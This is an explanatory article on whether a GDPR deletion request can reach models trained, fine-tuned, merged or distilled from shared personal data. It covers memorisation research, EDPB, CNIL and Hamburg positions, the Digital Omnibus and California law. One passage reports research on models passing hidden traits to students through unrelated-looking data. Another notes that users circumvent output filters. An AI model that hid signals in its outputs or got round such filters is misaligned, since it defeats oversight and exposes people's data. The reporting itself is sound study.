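# Can a deletion request propagate through a chain of models trained on shared data?

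## How one person's data ends up in many models

A deletion request is a person's legal demand that an organisation erase the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right, and the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data, must respond. Deletion from an ordinary database is simple in principle, because someone can find the person's rows and remove them.

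Machine learning complicates deletion in two ways. A model can retain information from a record after the record itself is deleted, and other people can copy the model, adapt it or use it to make further models. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical supply chain. A data provider collects records, a developer trains a model on them, and a distributor passes the model to a host, which runs it for users. The distributor and the host may both train it further on their own data. Each organisation usually knows little about the chain beyond those it deals with directly. The paper's title refers to models made from other models that nobody can readily trace back to their origins.

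### An invented example: 40 messages to a clinic

Suppose a patient leaves 40 voice messages with a clinic over two years. They mention a diagnosis, two drugs, a daughter's name and a street. The clinic, as controller, sends the recordings to a transcription vendor. The vendor is a processor, a firm that handles personal data only on a controller's instructions. It takes an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights, and trains it further on transcripts from many clinics, including the patient's 40, so that it will tidy and summarise medical speech. Whether the clinic's instructions cover this use is a legal question.

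A second firm buys access to the vendor's model but never sees the vendor's files. It sends the model a few hundred thousand prompts, saves the answers, trains a smaller model on them and puts that model online. A hobbyist downloads the smaller model, averages its weights with those of another model from the same family and publishes the result. The patient then asks the clinic to delete all of their data.

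The patient and the firms are made up. The steps are common practice.

### What training does to a record

A language model consists of numbers called weights and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute outputs from text. During training, a program feeds the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability.

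The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage y₁ … yₙ that follows a prompt p:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model reproduces a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so word-for-word recall requires a probability close to 100% for every token. If a model samples from its predicted probabilities and gives each token of a 50-token message a 90% chance, it will produce the whole message about one time in 200. At 99% per token, it will do so about three times in five.

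When the vendor trains the model on one of the patient's messages, a great many of the model's weights change slightly. The next message, from another patient at another clinic, changes many of the same weights again. After training, no weight belongs to a single patient, so the vendor can't look up one patient's data as it could a row in a database. Grasshoff and colleagues quote European regulators, who say that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (its weights). The model also runs without its training files, so deleting every recording would not change it.

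Nobody can tell from its training set what a model has retained. It may have retained nothing specific about the patient, or it may produce inferred or made-up claims about the patient that appear in no record.

### Memorisation

Much of what a model learns from 40 messages would be general, such as how people ask for a repeat prescription. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, distinguish this generalisation from the information a model stores about its particular dataset. They estimate that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits of such information per weight, or some 450 megabytes for a billion weights. That is far less than the text such models usually train on, so most of the detail must be lost. But it is also vastly more than 40 messages, so capacity alone can't determine whether a model has memorised the patient's messages.

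A model has memorised training data when its weights retain that data and someone can draw it out again. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use the word a little more broadly, for any training passage to which a model gives unusually high probability, and reserve "extraction" for passages that prompting reliably brings out. They also show that a model's output can suggest memorisation where there is none and fail to reveal it where it exists. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages it had never seen about 24% as often as those of Wikipedia passages from its training data, because short matches are often just predictable language. For books, a probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a 50-token passage, though nobody could run the model often enough to see that passage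 appear.

A hospital experiment closely resembles the invented clinic. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and checked its responses against those records. In 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may not be patients' (the paper's own example is a doctor signing a report), and the researchers deliberately left identifiers in the records to measure the leak directly. Removing the identifiers first would have reduced the leak but not eliminated it. When the researchers read 200 outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use or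 family circumstances, that fall outside the standard definition.

The rate at which the model reproduced 30 tokens in a row also rose with prompt length, from about 2% with a 50-token prompt to 28% with a 500-token one, although the same model without the hospital training already reached 7% at the longer length. In a related model, memorisation climbed steeply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A vendor that trains until its product works best will therefore train past the point where memorisation climbs steeply.

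### How the influence moves on

The simplest way for one person's data to reach several models is through a shared dataset. If the vendor shared its transcripts with a research partner, the partner would hold a second copy and could train a second model on it. The two models might memorise very different passages. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, on the same text with the same settings. The passages memorised by one family did not overlap at all with those memorised by the others. Failing to find the patient's data in one model is therefore poor evidence that it is absent from another.

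The vendor fine-tuned the open-weight model, meaning it trained the existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning can adjust all the weights, or it can freeze them and train a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to the originals, most often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Later fine-tuning does not reliably remove what a model has already memorised. Li and colleagues took Meditron-7B, a model already trained on medical text, and fine-tuned it for new tasks. Its rate of 50-token matches with one set of clinical guidelines fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. The overlap between what it had memorised before and after ranged from 50% to 87%, depending on the text and the length of the prompt; the paper's headline figure is 87%.

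Publishing a model spreads the data further, because each download is a complete copy of the weights. *modelDNA* (2026) counted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Open source AI project*, by Berkouk and Charles (2025) of the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes how personal data can pass from one model to the next. Model 1 trains on a dataset containing personal data, someone builds model 2 from model 1 and model 3 from model 2, and each is "likely" to contain the data. That is a fair presumption for fine-tuning, but the evidence is more mixed for merging and distillation.

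Merging combines the weights of several models into one set, with no further training. The simplest version is an average, θ = (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k, where θ₁ to θₖ are the weights of the parent models. Merging generally requires parents that descend from the same original model. Commercial developers also merge models. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a model for business use, describes merging separately trained specialist models as a core part of building it.

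Averaging models together weakens the memorisation of data that only one of the parent models was trained on. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of them common to all three. On their scale, 1.00 means no memorisation beyond the original GPT-2, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each parent scored 0.22 on its own articles. The merged model scored about 0.66 on articles that only one parent had been trained on, and 0.24 on the shared ones. So if the hobbyist's other model had not been trained on the patient's messages, merging would weaken their trace but not remove it. If both parents had learned from the vendor's model, the trace might remain almost intact.

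Merged models may be most likely to forget unusual records. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that the hardest 30% of training examples made up more than half of those that merged image classifiers forgot. Image labels are very different from voice messages, though, so the finding may not apply to them.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With full access to the teacher, the student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token; a firm that only buys answers trains its student on the written text. Borkar and colleagues tried both methods with a 12-billion-weight teacher and a student about a ninth of its size. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size, trained in the ordinary way, had not. The student that matched probabilities picked up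 18 of them, and the student that trained on written answers picked up 50 passages of this kind.

These numbers are small, and they probably overstate the leak, because the researchers prompted the teacher with the real openings of its training passages. The second firm in the invented case doesn't have those openings to use as prompts. But even when the average is low, a particular patient's data could still leak.

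Once saved, a model's answers are text that its owner can sell or publish. Anyone can then use that text to train another model, perhaps without knowing where it came from. Such synthetic text carries traces of the data the first model was trained on. A membership inference test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) built versions that use only the synthetic text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. A planted record had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the model itself. Out-of-place records left the strongest mark on the model but seldom surfaced in what it wrote. The team repeated its planted records to make leaks easier to see, so 40 messages that each occur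 once would presumably be harder to detect.

One model can also pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that favoured owls write only number sequences, and a student model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. The effect seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open-weight models it appeared or disappeared depending on the size of the LoRA add-on, mostly faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training, and was absent when they fine-tuned all the weights. These traits were preferences or tendencies, and neither paper shows personal details being passed on this way.

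*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. By that definition, the second firm's student model is not derived from the vendor's model. The broader definition is more useful for deletion requests because distillation can pass on the data's influence without copying any weights.

### Who holds what, and what a request could reach

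On the day the patient writes to the clinic, the invented chain looks like this.

| Party | The patient's messages | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Original recordings and transcripts | None | None |
| Transcription vendor | Recordings, transcripts, training files | The fine-tuned model | Any logs it keeps |
| Second firm | None | The student | Saved answers from the vendor's model |
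| Third party | None | A copy of the student; the merged model | Whatever it generates |
| People who use the merged model through a website | None | None | The answers they receive |

A request can propagate along this chain in three senses, and the answer may differ for each.

Passing on the notice means telling the organisations downstream about the request. The clinic knows its vendor, and the vendor has the second firm's billing address. But the second firm may have no list of the people who downloaded its student model, in which case the third party never learns of the request.

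Deleting the stored copies means erasing recordings, transcripts, backups and training files, along with any saved output that repeats something the patient said. The second firm could have a few such outputs among several hundred thousand answers without knowing it.

Removing the influence on trained models means changing or replacing the weights so that the 40 messages no longer affect what a model produces. This would have to be done for three models with three different owners, and deleting files changes none of them. After receiving the notice, the vendor could delete every recording and keep selling the same model. The third party has no recordings to delete, only a file of weights, and it can't tell from the file whether the weights carry a trace of the patient.

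## Deciding whether the request covers the model as well as the data

When the patient requests deletion, the clinic has to decide whether the patient has a legal ground for it and whether the patient's personal data includes the weights of a model trained on the 40 messages. The vendor may have to decide the same questions, because the GDPR treats it as a controller for the training if it trained the model for its own purposes and not on the clinic's instructions.

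### The grounds for deletion and the exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the "right to be forgotten", obliges a controller to delete a person's data on request only if at least one of six grounds applies.

| Ground in Article 17 | The patient's 40 messages |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose | Likely for the vendor's recordings, once it has delivered the transcripts |
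| The person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis | Only if the clinic or vendor relied on consent |
| The person objects and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | Possible if the vendor relied on its "legitimate interests" |
| The processing was unlawful | Possible if the vendor had no legal basis for training on the messages |
| EU or national law requires deletion | Depends on the country's rules for health records |
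| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | Does not apply |

Article 9 prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. Transcribing a message so that a doctor can read it fits the medical exception, but training a commercial product on the message is much harder to fit under it. Unlawful processing may therefore be the patient's best ground against the vendor.

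Even when there is a valid ground for deletion, the controller may keep data needed for any of five reasons: freedom of expression and information; a legal duty or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics that deletion would seriously impair; and legal claims. Many countries require clinics to keep medical records for years, so this clinic may have to keep the transcripts in the patient's file. But each exception covers only what its purpose requires, so the clinic's duty to keep a medical record does not justify the vendor keeping a training copy of the same message.

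None of the five exceptions mentions cost or technical difficulty. This omission hardly matters for an ordinary database, but it is the main point in dispute for a model, because the surest way to remove one person's data from a model is to retrain it.

### When a lawsuit suspends deletion

The exception for legal claims can affect people who have nothing to do with the claim. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers later argued that chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order expressly included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days.

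OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and many business customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving new logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

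For about four and a half months, OpenAI kept chats even after users deleted them. To refuse a European user's deletion request, it could not have relied on the GDPR's exception for legal duties, which covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, not an American court order. OpenAI would have had to use the exception for legal claims and show that it was necessary to keep the chats of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. The order covered only stored copies, so it did not require OpenAI to preserve any model unchanged, and its end did not oblige the company to change one.

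### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If nobody could realistically obtain information about an identifiable person from the vendor's model, the model is anonymous, and the patient has no right under Article 17 to have it changed. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, how to tell whether a model is anonymous. The board answered on 17 December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024.

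The board rejected the idea that training always turns personal data into something anonymous. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, quotes its view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Some models plainly fail. The board's examples include a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings in order to imitate that voice. For other models, the answer depends on two likelihoods, and both must be insignificant:

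- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
- that queries to the model would produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use, so it matters who can reach the model. An internal tool that 20 employees use faces fewer kinds of attack than weights that anyone can download. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that the board also refers authorities to 2014 guidance on anonymisation. Its criteria are whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them.

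The developer must show that its model passes. An authority will look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether its training method limited memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks, such as membership inference and reconstruction of training records. If the documents don't show that these measures worked, the authority can find, without extracting any training data itself, that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance.

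This standard is demanding because it protects each person in the training set, while test results usually describe averages. Even if only one record in 10,000 leaks, that patient has not been protected. A clean test is also weak evidence, since Cooper and colleagues found that a model can memorise a passage that no practical amount of prompting would bring out. This may help the developer legally, because a leak nobody could realistically trigger is arguably insignificant, but the developer still wouldn't know what untried prompts might reveal. A vendor that fine-tuned on transcripts with the names left in, as Li and colleagues did with their hospital records, would struggle to meet the standard.

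The Opinion is not binding law. In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) told national authorities to take "utmost account" of it in individual cases and mentioned that the board could follow up with a binding decision.

### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

Suppose the vendor had no right to train on the patient's messages, and a hospital in another city that never had the messages now runs the vendor's model. The board considered this situation too, and its answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

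If it does, the hospital must be able to show that it made an appropriate check before using the model. The board expects the hospital to ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has already found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the data. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data protection law site, this amounts to a heavy duty to investigate and keep records. If the hospital skipped the check, the vendor's conduct could put the hospital's own use of the model in doubt.

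If the model is truly anonymous by the time the hospital starts using it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the vendor's earlier breach doesn't affect whether the hospital's use is lawful. The hospital must still lawfully handle whatever its staff type into the model. If the vendor runs the model itself and it still contains personal data, authorities must decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of its later use.

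These rules give a developer a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous, because that would free both its own later use of the model and its customers' use. The rules fit less well further down the invented chain, because the board had in mind an organisation that deploys the developer's model, while the second firm trained a new student model on answers from the vendor's model. The student would presumably need its own assessment, since it could pass the anonymity test even if the vendor's model failed.

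### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority gave a much simpler answer in a discussion paper. It argued that large language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one is not processing under the GDPR.

Hamburg argued that a trained model contains numbers describing how tokens, often fragments of words, relate to one another, and that no token or weight refers to a particular person. The EU's highest court has treated some numbers as personal data, such as the IP addresses that identify internet connections, but only because someone could use them to look up a person. A fragment of a surname can't be used that way. Hamburg acknowledged that researchers had extracted training text from models, but replied that such attacks generally take disproportionate effort and that an output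 matching a real person's details may be a coincidence.

On this view, the patient could ask the vendor to delete the recordings and complain about anything the model generated about the patient, but could not demand a change to the weights. Hamburg also concluded that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The hospital would then not need to investigate the vendor.

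This is partly right, because a match can be a coincidence, as Cooper and colleagues found. But the point about tokens would apply equally to a compressed or encrypted file, which contains no readable names but still holds personal data for anyone who can open it. The answer depends on how hard it is to get the data out, which varies from model to model. Li and colleagues extracted thousands of identifiers from their hospital model by prompting it, which is hardly disproportionate effort for anyone who already has part of a record.

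The EDPB's test is applied case by case, so no single rule covers every language model. The French authority, however, says that large language models trained on public sources generally do contain personal data that people can extract, especially about public figures.

Courts have split over a similar question in copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics which OpenAI's models had memorised were reproduced in the weights. A week earlier, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the pictures it trained on. The cases involved different laws, kinds of model and evidence, so they may conflict less than they seem to, and neither court decided what counts as personal data.

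### How the French authority would handle a request

The most practical guidance comes from CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (5 January 2026). CNIL says people can exercise their rights over a training set and over a model, unless the model is anonymous. It recommends that a controller tell the person whether it took the request to mean the training set or the model, and what it did about each, particularly if it deleted the training data but left the model unchanged.

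#### Finding the person

A controller has to find a person's data before it can delete it, which can be difficult even in the training set. A developer that has removed names from the data doesn't have to keep them, or the training set itself, just to answer later requests. If it can't identify the person, it can say so, and the person may then send something to help, such as a username, a photograph or a web page address. The patient in the invented case could offer a phone number and the dates of the calls.

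CNIL says the person's presence in the model is sometimes obvious, for instance because the developer built the model to output its training data, and that in other cases someone has to investigate. If the controller still has the training set, CNIL suggests searching it for the person's data, then checking whether the model memorised that data. If the training set is gone, the controller can work out what kinds of data the model is likely to have kept and query the model for them. For generative models, CNIL recommends a set procedure with carefully chosen prompts.

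The developer of a model trained on scraped web pages may also ask the person for prompts that reveal their data. CNIL suggests that the person could give the model part of the training text about them and ask it to finish the text. CNIL warns that the answer may be invented, or may come from a web search or a database attached to the model. If it comes from a database, the weights might not contain the person's data, and the request may need to go to whoever runs the database.

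If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends that the controller say so. If the controller still has the training data, it should confirm that it trained the model on the person's data and that the model may have stored some of it.

CNIL accepts that, with today's methods, controllers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person. Grasshoff and colleagues see a "dangerous loophole" in this concession, because a controller could use it to refuse almost every request about a model. The GDPR also doesn't oblige anyone to gather extra data just to identify a person, and attacking a model to find one patient may expose others.

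The loophole seems real, and asking people for prompts widens it. Someone worried about a public chatbot can at least try it, but the patient has never used the vendor's model, may not know it exists, and doesn't remember the exact words of a message left two years ago. The vendor has the transcripts, so it is far better placed to run the test.

#### Weighing the cost

If the controller finds the person in the model, CNIL weighs how sensitive the data is, and what harm its disclosure could do, against how feasible and burdensome it would be to remove. The burden can be computational, environmental, human or financial. CNIL connects this balancing to the controller's freedom to conduct a business.

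In CNIL's first example, a large language model trained on many public sources gives users accurate information about the roles of public figures. One of these public figures asks to be erased from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, so CNIL says the developer may in principle refuse.

In the other example, a developer trains a model on real claims to help insurance companies. The developer doesn't make the model anonymous because that would hurt its performance. A claimant who never objected to being in the training set discovers that certain questions make the model reveal how much he received. CNIL says the controller must in principle propose solutions. The controller therefore can't simply refuse, but CNIL doesn't order it to retrain the model.

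The two cases differ in how private the information is, whether the person has a public role and how much it would cost to act. So they don't settle what happens when these factors favour different outcomes, for example when a very expensive model reveals a private person's diagnosis. CNIL also says that false statements, such as an invented crime or a report that a living person is dead, can weigh in the person's favour. It warns that if methods for removing data improve, controllers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

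The cost test can be challenged on legal grounds. CNIL reasons that the right to erasure largely follows from the right to object, which lets a controller refuse if it has compelling reasons of its own. This reasoning fits people who object to otherwise lawful training better than people whose data the developer had no right to use, because the ground of unlawful processing involves no such balancing. Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars, Juliussen and co-authors, who argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining because only retraining comes with a proven guarantee. CNIL's approach is more workable for a developer that receives requests every day, but it lets a company improve its legal position by building a model that costs more to fix.

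The patient's case looks closer to the insurance claimant's. The messages concern a diagnosis, and the vendor could start again from the original open-weight model and repeat only its own fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a large model from scratch. But the claimant had seen his settlement appear in an answer. The patient has seen nothing similar, so the request may fail at the earlier step.

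#### Accepting an output filter instead

An output filter is a check outside the model that blocks or masks certain outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective answer to a request. Where retraining is disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently, it accepts filters if the controller shows that they are effective and that users can't bypass them.

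A filter can also serve as a stopgap. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the work is complex and it tells the person about the extension. CNIL lets developers collect requests and handle them together in a periodic retraining. If the retraining can't happen by the deadline, the developer uses a filter until it does.

CNIL prefers general filters, such as ones that detect and replace personal details in any answer, over a list of people who have asked for deletion. Such a list is itself sensitive. It can also expose the people on it, because if a model answers questions about everyone except one person, users may infer that this person was in the training data and asked for deletion.

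The condition that users can't get round a filter may be impossible to meet if taken literally. Grasshoff and colleagues point to documented cases of people circumventing filters, and would keep filters for emergencies in which every other measure is disproportionate. CNIL says that the strongest filters are part of the system around the model, so the organisation that runs the model has to put them in place. A filter on the vendor's website doesn't restrict someone who has a copy of the weights. Legally, then, a filter can be an acceptable response to a deletion request even though the data stays in the model.

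### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon write a similar compromise into the GDPR itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would add an exception to the ban on using health data and other sensitive data. The exception would apply when such data remains in a training set or model although the developer doesn't need it.

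Under the exception in the February draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data, and to remove any they later found in their datasets or models. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. The draft's typical example of disproportionate effort is memorised data, where removal would mean re-engineering the model.

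Member states then narrowed the exception. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a May version that covered only "incidental and residual" data, required developers to document what they did, and excluded anything users type into prompts. Barczentewicz wanted broader reform but still thinks the exception is useful, because anyone who trains on text from the whole web will collect some sensitive data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states kept an exception for AI training in the position they agreed in October.

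The exception would make some training lawful whose legality is now doubtful, and so weaken unlawful processing as a ground for erasure, though it would not amend Article 17 itself. It would do little for the hypothetical vendor. That vendor chose its training messages because they were medical, so the health data in its model is not residual.

Another amendment concerns the legal basis for training on personal data in general. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would have let developers rely on their legitimate interests but given people an unconditional right to object. That right would have helped with deletion requests, because developers could no longer have rejected an objection by citing compelling reasons of their own. According to Barczentewicz, the May draft removed both the article and the unconditional right.

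The article has since returned without the right. *AI*, an October 2026 statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, says that the member states' text includes it as Article 88bis and refers only to people's existing right to object. noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and says that the interests of AI companies would generally prevail over those of users. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) is more restrained and says that the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interests would remain the legal basis. On either account, a person who objected to training would still face a balancing of interests.

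None of this is law yet, so a request that arrives at the clinic this winter falls under the current GDPR. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament must still agree its own, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before the two sides can negotiate a final text. EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). In late November, Kitson reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent (*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, 2026).

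### California's answer

California has settled by statute the point on which Hamburg and the EDPB differ. Its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives people a right to have businesses delete their personal information. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

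A Californian business therefore can't argue that its model falls outside the law merely because the weights contain no readable text. But the amendment doesn't say how to delete information from a model, or whether an output filter would be enough. The wording may even favour filters, because a business could argue that a system is no longer capable of outputting a person's information if a filter reliably blocks it. The opposing argument is that the model behind the filter can still output that information.

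The right to delete is also narrower than in Europe. It covers information the business collected from the person making the request, so it may not reach what a developer scraped from other people's websites. The Act also largely excludes medical information governed by health privacy laws. If the invented clinic were in California, the patient's request would probably fall under those laws instead. The main federal one, HIPAA, lets patients see and correct their records but gives them no right to have those records deleted.

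## Passing the request to vendors and other recipients

Suppose the clinic accepts the patient's request, at least for the recordings. It must then make the vendor act, and must also tell anyone else it gave the messages to. Under the GDPR, Article 28 governs processors, Article 19 covers recipients in general, and Article 17(2) applies when a controller has made the data public.

### Instructing the vendor

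Under Article 28, a controller may use a processor only under a binding contract. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, help it answer people's requests, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The vendor needs the clinic's authorisation to hire a cloud company to store the recordings. It must also impose the same duties on the cloud company by contract, and it stays liable to the clinic if that company doesn't meet them. An instruction to delete can therefore pass through several layers of subcontractors, with someone answerable at each layer. Article 28 has no exception based on the effort involved, so the clinic can't avoid instructing its vendor because the work is tedious.

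But the clinic can instruct the vendor only about data the vendor holds on the clinic's behalf, such as recordings kept for transcription. If the vendor is the controller for the training copies, the vendor has to decide for itself what Article 17 requires. The clinic can then only send a notice about those copies, and perhaps sue if the contract forbade training.

### Notifying other recipients

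Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that has erased data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". If the data subject asks, the controller must also say who the recipients are.

The duty under Article 19 begins only when data is erased. If the clinic lawfully kept everything in the patient's medical file, it would not have to tell anyone that the patient had asked for deletion. If it deletes the recordings and keeps the transcripts, it has to report only the deletion of the recordings. A developer that responds with an output filter could argue that it has nothing to report because it has erased nothing.

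Article 19 also does not expressly order the recipient to delete anything. A recipient that is itself a controller must apply Article 17 to its own use of the data, and it may have a reason to keep the data that did not apply to the sender. The patient can add pressure by asking the clinic who received the data and writing to each recipient. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask who received their data generally have a right to the recipients' names, not just categories such as "IT companies". CNIL applies the right of access to models too, so a person whose data is in a model can ask who received the model and, if the controller did not build it, where it came from.

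Article 19 requires notices only downstream, which is a problem if the patient finds the hobbyist's merged model first. The Court partly filled this gap in *Proximus* (2022). A man asked Proximus, a Belgian telecom company, to leave his details out of its telephone directories. Proximus did so, but a routine update from the man's operator put them back. Relying on a controller's general duty to ensure and demonstrate compliance, the Court held that an authority may require a directory publisher to inform both the operator that supplied the details and the other publishers to which it had passed them. It also held that when several controllers rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw that consent by telling any one of them. However, model developers seldom rely on a shared consent, and Proximus knew exactly which companies it exchanged data with.

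The GDPR does not define "disproportionate effort", but CNIL says it depends on the available technology and the cost. Emailing one vendor can hardly be disproportionate, while tracing thousands of anonymous downloaders probably is. Cases in between depend largely on the controller's own records. A company that never listed its recipients has made it impossible to notify them, and Article 19 does not settle whether the company can rely on an impossibility it created. The general duty to demonstrate compliance suggests that it shouldn't be able to.

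### Three ways of supplying a model

This applies to a model only if the model itself contains personal data. For models that do, Grasshoff and colleagues divide the duties according to how the controller supplies the model.

#### A model offered only as a service

Customers of a hosted model send prompts to the vendor's computers and receive answers, but never the weights. When the vendor replaces the model, every customer uses the new version from their next prompt. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that the controller has to update the model only on its own site.

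That is right about the weights, but the customer has already received the model's answers. If one of them repeated the patient's diagnosis alongside a name, the customer received personal data, and Article 19 could apply to that answer. The vendor would know this only if it had kept its logs and searched them. Replacing the vendor's model would not change the second firm's saved answers or its student model.

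#### A model handed to known recipients

If the vendor instead gives the weights to ten hospitals, each hospital is a recipient, and under Article 19 the vendor must tell all ten about the erasure. CNIL also expects a developer that has retrained its model to supply the new version and, if necessary, bind its customers by contract to use it.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so sending it to ten hospitals is easy. Sending it to thousands of recipients creates substantial traffic, and Grasshoff and colleagues know of no established technique for reducing that traffic. A hospital that has fine-tuned its copy would also lose its adjustments if it replaced that copy with the new file.

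The vendor's duty ends with the organisations it supplied. If one hospital passed the model to a university, the hospital must tell the university, but only after erasing something itself.

#### A model published for anyone to download

Article 17(2) applies when a controller has made personal data public and has to erase it. The controller must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers using the data that the person wants them to erase any links to it or copies of it. Unlike Article 19, this covers controllers that the publisher has no relationship with. The publisher only has to inform controllers, so it need not try to reach someone who runs the model at home for purely private purposes and therefore falls outside the GDPR.

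Grasshoff and colleagues call it "nearly impossible" to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model. Their example is Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, which has more than a billion downloads. That figure must include many repeat downloads, but even a small fraction of it would be far too many people to trace. A publisher could reasonably post a notice on the model's page, withdraw the old version and email anyone who registered, though the notice would reach only people who return to the page. In *Proximus* the Court accepted that an authority could order the company to inform search engines, which are few and easy to find, unlike the people who hold copies of a model.

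The researchers suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like that of ordinary software. They acknowledge that bandwidth and weak enforcement are obstacles. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also run it offline, where it would not receive updates.

### Interfaces, logs, versions and contracts

CNIL recommends several ways to help notices reach vendors and other recipients. Most work only if the controller sets them up before the first request arrives.

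For shared datasets, particularly in the riskiest cases, it recommends application programming interfaces, which let one organisation's software fetch data from another's. If the vendor's research partner reads transcripts through an interface and keeps no copy, a deletion at the vendor takes effect the next time the partner reads the data. For partners that keep copies, the interface can deliver a list of deleted records for their software to remove.

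Where an interface isn't practical, CNIL wants controllers to at least log downloads so they know whom to inform. Hugging Face already lets publishers require users to log in and share contact details before downloading a model. Such a log omits anyone who got the model from a colleague or from a copy uploaded elsewhere.

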